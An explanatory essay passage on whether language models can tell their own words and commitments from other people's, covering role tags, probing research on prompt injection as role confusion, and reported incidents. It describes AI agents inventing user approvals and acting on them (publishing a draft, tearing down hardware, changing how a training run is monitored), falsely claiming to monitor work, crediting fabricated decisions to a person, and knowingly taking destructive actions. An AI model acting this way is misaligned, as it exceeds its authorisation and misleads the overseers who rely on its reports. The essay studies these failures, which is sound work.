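Vague requests played a part in about 61% of the troubled conversations, or 30% of all conversations. The study has no category for binding errors, so any that occurred could have been counted as misreadings or as the model's own failures. It also leaves out coding agents such as Claude Code, which often work long enough to need compaction.

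Binding failures are therefore probably a minor cause of trouble in ordinary chats with current models. They matter more when users switch tasks or consider several alternatives, and the loss of instructions in summaries is a serious problem for agents that can delete things. Repeating the request and keeping a record work well in those cases, but if the user never gave a detail, someone has to ask for it or explain it. Shao and colleagues found that friction led to something useful in 67% of cases where users probed for a misunderstanding, for example by asking a clarifying question, and in 62% where they corrected one directly.

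## Can a model tell its own words and commitments from other people's?

An assistant also has to keep track of its own words and commitments. If it told Ann in the morning that it would order her tea by noon, it should later attribute that promise to itself, not to Bob.

People seldom confuse what they said with what they heard, because speaking and hearing are such different experiences. A language model has no such difference to go on. The developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and the model's own earlier replies all reach it as one stream of text. The software around the model divides this stream with role tags, markers that label the source of the text that follows. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, distinguish five roles:

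- **System:** the developer's standing instructions, which outrank the user's.
- **User:** requests from a person, which the model should answer but not trust blindly.
- **Reasoning:** the model's own working, which it should trust and act on.
- **Assistant:** the model's replies to the user.
- **Tool:** material from outside, such as a web page, which the model should use as information and never obey.

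The tags began as a formatting trick. An early model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?", so people typed "User" before the question and "Assistant" after it to show that an answer should come next. Developers later replaced these labels with tags that only the software is supposed to insert.

A tag marks where a passage begins, but the passage may run to thousands of tokens, and the model has to link all of them to the right speaker. If it fails, it can attribute words to the wrong person even when it recalls the whole conversation accurately.

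### Messages that nobody sent

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have noticed it mistaking its own words for theirs. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two cases from January 2026. In one, he asked Claude to preview a draft article and point out its five worst errors. Claude found five bad typos, then wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the draft. When he asked what had happened, Claude insisted that he had written the message.

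In the other case, Claude had failed to find some cheap flights and asked whether to search again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, saying that this was enough and that he would check the missing routes himself. So it invented both a message from the user and a commitment by him.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, April 2026) collects similar cases that other people reported. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive Nvidia chip) and said the user had given that instruction. In another, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as permission.

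The online post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 while they monitored training runs with nobody present. Between checks, Claude wrote itself a message labelled "Human", sometimes with a request to change how it was monitoring the run, and then complied. In a case that a reader added, Claude had asked whether to save some work. The transcript then showed a notice that a background job had finished, followed by "Yes, please commit" and a new instruction about a default setting. The user stopped Claude and said he hadn't typed that. Claude agreed that the message wasn't his, although it might have agreed with whatever he told it.

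These are anecdotes from people who happened to be looking, so they can't show how often this happens.

### Did the model or the software get it wrong?

This could happen in two ways. The software could put a "user" tag on text that Claude wrote, in which case Claude would be right to rely on the tag. Or Claude could write a message in the user's voice and later mistake it for a real one, which would be the model's own error.

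Dwyer at first blamed the software, partly because Claude was so confident that he had written the message. But Claude sees only the text, and could be just as confident if it had mistaken its own words for his. Dwyer later added that several people doubted his explanation because users had seen similar behaviour with other models and programs, including ChatGPT's website. The behaviour also seemed to happen mostly when a conversation was nearing the maximum length the model can process. That is consistent with the model losing track of who wrote what in a long text, but the software also often summarises the conversation at that point, which could cause the same error.

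*Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (May 2026) is a report about Opus 4.7 in Cursor, a coding program from another company. The user saw messages he had not sent, including "I choose B" in Chinese. It is simpler to suppose that the model wrote these messages than that two companies made the same labelling mistake.

A model can certainly write a user's words as well as its own. It first learns to predict text of every kind, including both sides of a conversation. The later training that turns it into an assistant normally doesn't correct its predictions of the user's words. This gives the model no practice at writing them, but it doesn't remove the ability. In *What Claude Saw Below*, Claude answered a user's open-ended prompt with a request to rewrite a story about a duck, phrased as if a user had made it, and an invented dialogue with both speakers labelled.

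The software may still contribute to the error. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) analyses one developer's records of 88 Claude Code sessions and reports that 86.7% of the 17,305 entries labelled "user" did not plausibly come from a person. Most of these were tool results or text that Claude Code had inserted itself. In such sessions, the "user" label alone does not prove to the model that a person wrote the text.

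Gaps in the conversation seem to matter too. In the background job case, a notice arrived where the user's reply should have been, and Claude apparently wrote the reply itself. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) points to a similar report, in which Opus 4.8 invented tool output and even a user instruction when some of its tool calls had been cancelled or seemed to return nothing.

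Anthropic has changed Claude Code so that notices about background tasks state explicitly that no human input has occurred. The release note says this is to stop Claude acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The change suggests that Claude invents the approvals in response to the notices, rather than that the software puts false labels on Claude's text. According to the programmer Willison, Opus 4.8 also accepts system messages in the middle of a conversation, so software no longer has to present every new instruction as the user's.

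Most likely, Claude writes these messages itself and the software sometimes makes this easier. The raw text the model received, with its tags, would settle individual cases, but the public screenshots show only what the program displayed.

### How does a model recognise a speaker?

A model that writes a false message can make a separate error by believing it. That should be impossible if the model relies on the tags, because the message is part of its own turn. Ye and colleagues tested which cues models rely on.

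They trained role probes, which read from a model's activity what role it assigns to each token. Real conversations are poor training material for such a probe, because text with a "user" tag nearly always sounds like a user as well, and the probe could learn to detect either. The team instead took passages of general text and put the same passage inside each of the five tags. The words were identical, so the probe could learn only the difference that the tag made. For a token $t$ with activity $h_t$, it gives a probability for each role, such as

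$$\text{reasoning score}(t)=P(\text{reasoning}\mid h_t)$$

The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening between a user and GPT-OSS-20b, which reasoned before it replied. They ran the same words through the model three times, with different tags each time, and averaged the probe's score over the passages that were originally the model's reasoning.

| Tags | Reasoning score of the model's reasoning |
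|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| One "user" tag around everything | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's words scored only 3% and the model's replies 5%, so the probe worked on conversations even though it wasn't trained on any. Surprisingly, the tags made almost no difference. When the tags falsely marked the reasoning as the user's, the reasoning got a user score of just 2%. Something else about the text, most likely its style, had the same effect on the model's activity as the tag.

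The same thing happened when the team took users' messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside "tool" tags, as if they had come from a web page. In four open models, the average user score stayed between 76% and 88%, and the tool score never rose above 20%.

The score depends on position as well as style. For system text, it fell steadily with distance from the start of the input, and adding more system tags later in the input did not raise it. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why the later parts of long system prompts have less effect.

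They conclude that models have a single internal feature for both being the user's text and sounding like it, but the probe doesn't quite establish this. It was trained to find the directions in which a tag changes the model's activity on neutral text, and style turned out to push the activity the same way. The model might also record the tag in other directions, which could be tested with a probe trained on texts whose style and tags conflict. The five role scores also have to add up to 100%, so a high score for one role forces the others down. Still, the higher an instruction planted in outside text scores as the user's, the more often the model obeys it.

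Training encourages a model to rely on style because style and tags agree almost everywhere in the training data, so a model that does this will rarely be wrong. Ann's name gives no clue to her drink, but the style of a text usually suggests whether a user wrote it. Some of Li and Webb's small networks took a similar shortcut when each word kept one role throughout training.

If Claude works the same way, it would internally represent a message it wrote in Dwyer's voice as Dwyer's, despite the assistant tag. This would be a swap, because Claude would have paired the message with the wrong speaker, rather than a failure to use a correct pairing. But the four models that Ye and colleagues probed have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody outside Anthropic can probe Claude.

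Some of the slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found depend on who is currently speaking rather than on a fixed identity such as user or assistant, which is another reason to expect models to have trouble telling their own words and commitments from other people's.

A test by Anthropic comes closer to measuring whether Claude can recognise its own words. Each model wrote fake user messages from summaries of conversations, then judged which transcripts were real, according to *Section 7*, a summary of part of the system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview.

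| Model | Score above chance |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.01 |

Mythos Preview did best, even though it had the hardest fakes to detect, because the user messages it invented contained long file paths, typos and unexplained commands. Haiku often mistook signs of a human writer for signs of AI. Opus 4.6, one of the models that wrote itself messages in Claude Code, was only modestly better than chance even when it was looking for fakes, which nothing prompts it to do during ordinary work.

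### What would it mean for a model to have a commitment?

When the assistant tells Ann "I'll order your tea by noon", the statement has the three parts of any pairing about a state of mind. The holder is the assistant, the attitude is a commitment, and the content is ordering tea by noon. Whether a model can intend anything in the human sense is a separate question. In a modest sense, it has a commitment if three things are true:

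1. The promise is still available to it, in the text or in its notes.
2. It takes the promise to be its own.
3. It acts differently because of the promise.

The third is the hardest to establish, because an assistant that orders the tea may do so only because Ann wants tea. One could test this by giving the model the same conversation twice, with the promise made by the model in one version and by a second assistant in the other. If the model behaves the same way both times, it is following the plan regardless of who made the promise.

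An assigned goal is slightly different because it starts as the user's and the agent adopts it. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent gradually stops pursuing such a goal during a long job. The term describes only the behaviour, which can have at least three causes that call for different remedies.

| What happened to the promise | If Ann asks who was going to order the tea | What should help |
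|---|---|---|
| The assistant forgot it | "Nobody, as far as I know" | Repeating the promise |
| The assistant credited it to someone else | "Bob was" | Correcting the name |
| The assistant broke it knowingly | "I was" | Neither of these |

An assistant that broke its promise knowingly might also lie about it, so the answers are not conclusive on their own.

### Forgotten commitments

The clearest cases of forgetting happen because the software deletes text. Many reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. Documentation cited in the post on invented user messages describes this for models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, and for older Claude models. Claude models from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards keep their reasoning by default, although the program that runs them may still discard it. If a model decides something in its reasoning and doesn't mention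 it in its reply, the decision can be lost when the user sends the next message.

A bug in Claude Code showed what happens when an agent loses the record of its reasoning. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes a change Anthropic made on 26 March to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but, in the words of Anthropic's engineers, "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Better binding would not have helped, because the text containing Claude's reasons was gone.

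The same is true of the inbox agent in the previous section. It deleted emails after being told to wait, which would count as goal drift, but a summary had already dropped that instruction from the text.

Other lapses are harder to classify. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi describes failures from Anthropic's system card for that model. Claude lost track of a key testing goal in one case, and in another it said it was monitoring some pull requests (proposed changes to a program) when it wasn't. The user couldn't tell whether Claude had forgotten to monitor them, had assumed that a background process was doing it, or had made the claim without any grounds.

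### A decision in someone else's name

Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, describes a commitment credited to the wrong person. At his workplace, a team of agents writes software and saves notes in a shared store for later agents to read. While watching one agent's reasoning, Philip Ward saw a line that read roughly "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. The agent could not tell him where the claim had come from. An earlier agent had apparently written it into a document, and Ward says this has happened a few times.

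The agent he caught had correctly read a note that named Phil and believed it, but the note was wrong. Ward thinks an earlier agent made the decision up, and he blames the way agents describe shared projects, with phrases like "we decided" and "you approved". The earlier agent might instead have read too much into something he did say. Its original conversation could show which happened, but the note recorded only the result.

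A false note can mislead every agent that later reads the store, while an invented message in Claude Code affects one conversation. The note is also unusually hard for agents to correct. They may question an outdated or doubtful note, but in Ward's experience they stop questioning a decision once it has a person's name on it, even when it is plainly a bad one. They have learned to defer to people, so they defer to the note as well. If the decision leads to an accident, anyone relying on the record will also blame the wrong party.

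Taking people's names out of the notes would not solve this, because Ward sometimes wants later agents to treat his decisions as settled. It would probably help if the software, not the agent, recorded who wrote each line, and if every decision credited to a person linked to the message in which that person made it. An agent could then check who made each decision.

### Commitments broken knowingly

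A model can also keep track of a rule correctly and still break it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal activity indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If that is right, the model has neither lost the rule nor attributed it to the wrong source, so reminding it of the rule should do little good. The finding is about rules in general, though, not promises the model had made.

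It is not always clear whether a model is confused or knowingly breaking the rules. An agent that overstates what a user authorised could be misremembering, or it could be stretching the facts to get a task done. A reader of *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* worried about a combination of the two. A model that wants to skip a difficult test, but has been told not to, might invent a message in which the user allows it. If the model then believes the message, it can skip the test and still think it is following instructions.

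Nobody has shown that models invent user messages because the messages serve their interests. The invented messages in the known cases were often pointless or against the model's interest, such as one telling Claude to stop looking for flights before it had finished. One could test this by comparing how often a model invents permission for something that makes its task easier with how often it invents an order that makes the task harder. If the model is simply confused about who is speaking, the two errors should be about equally common after adjusting for what it expects users to say.
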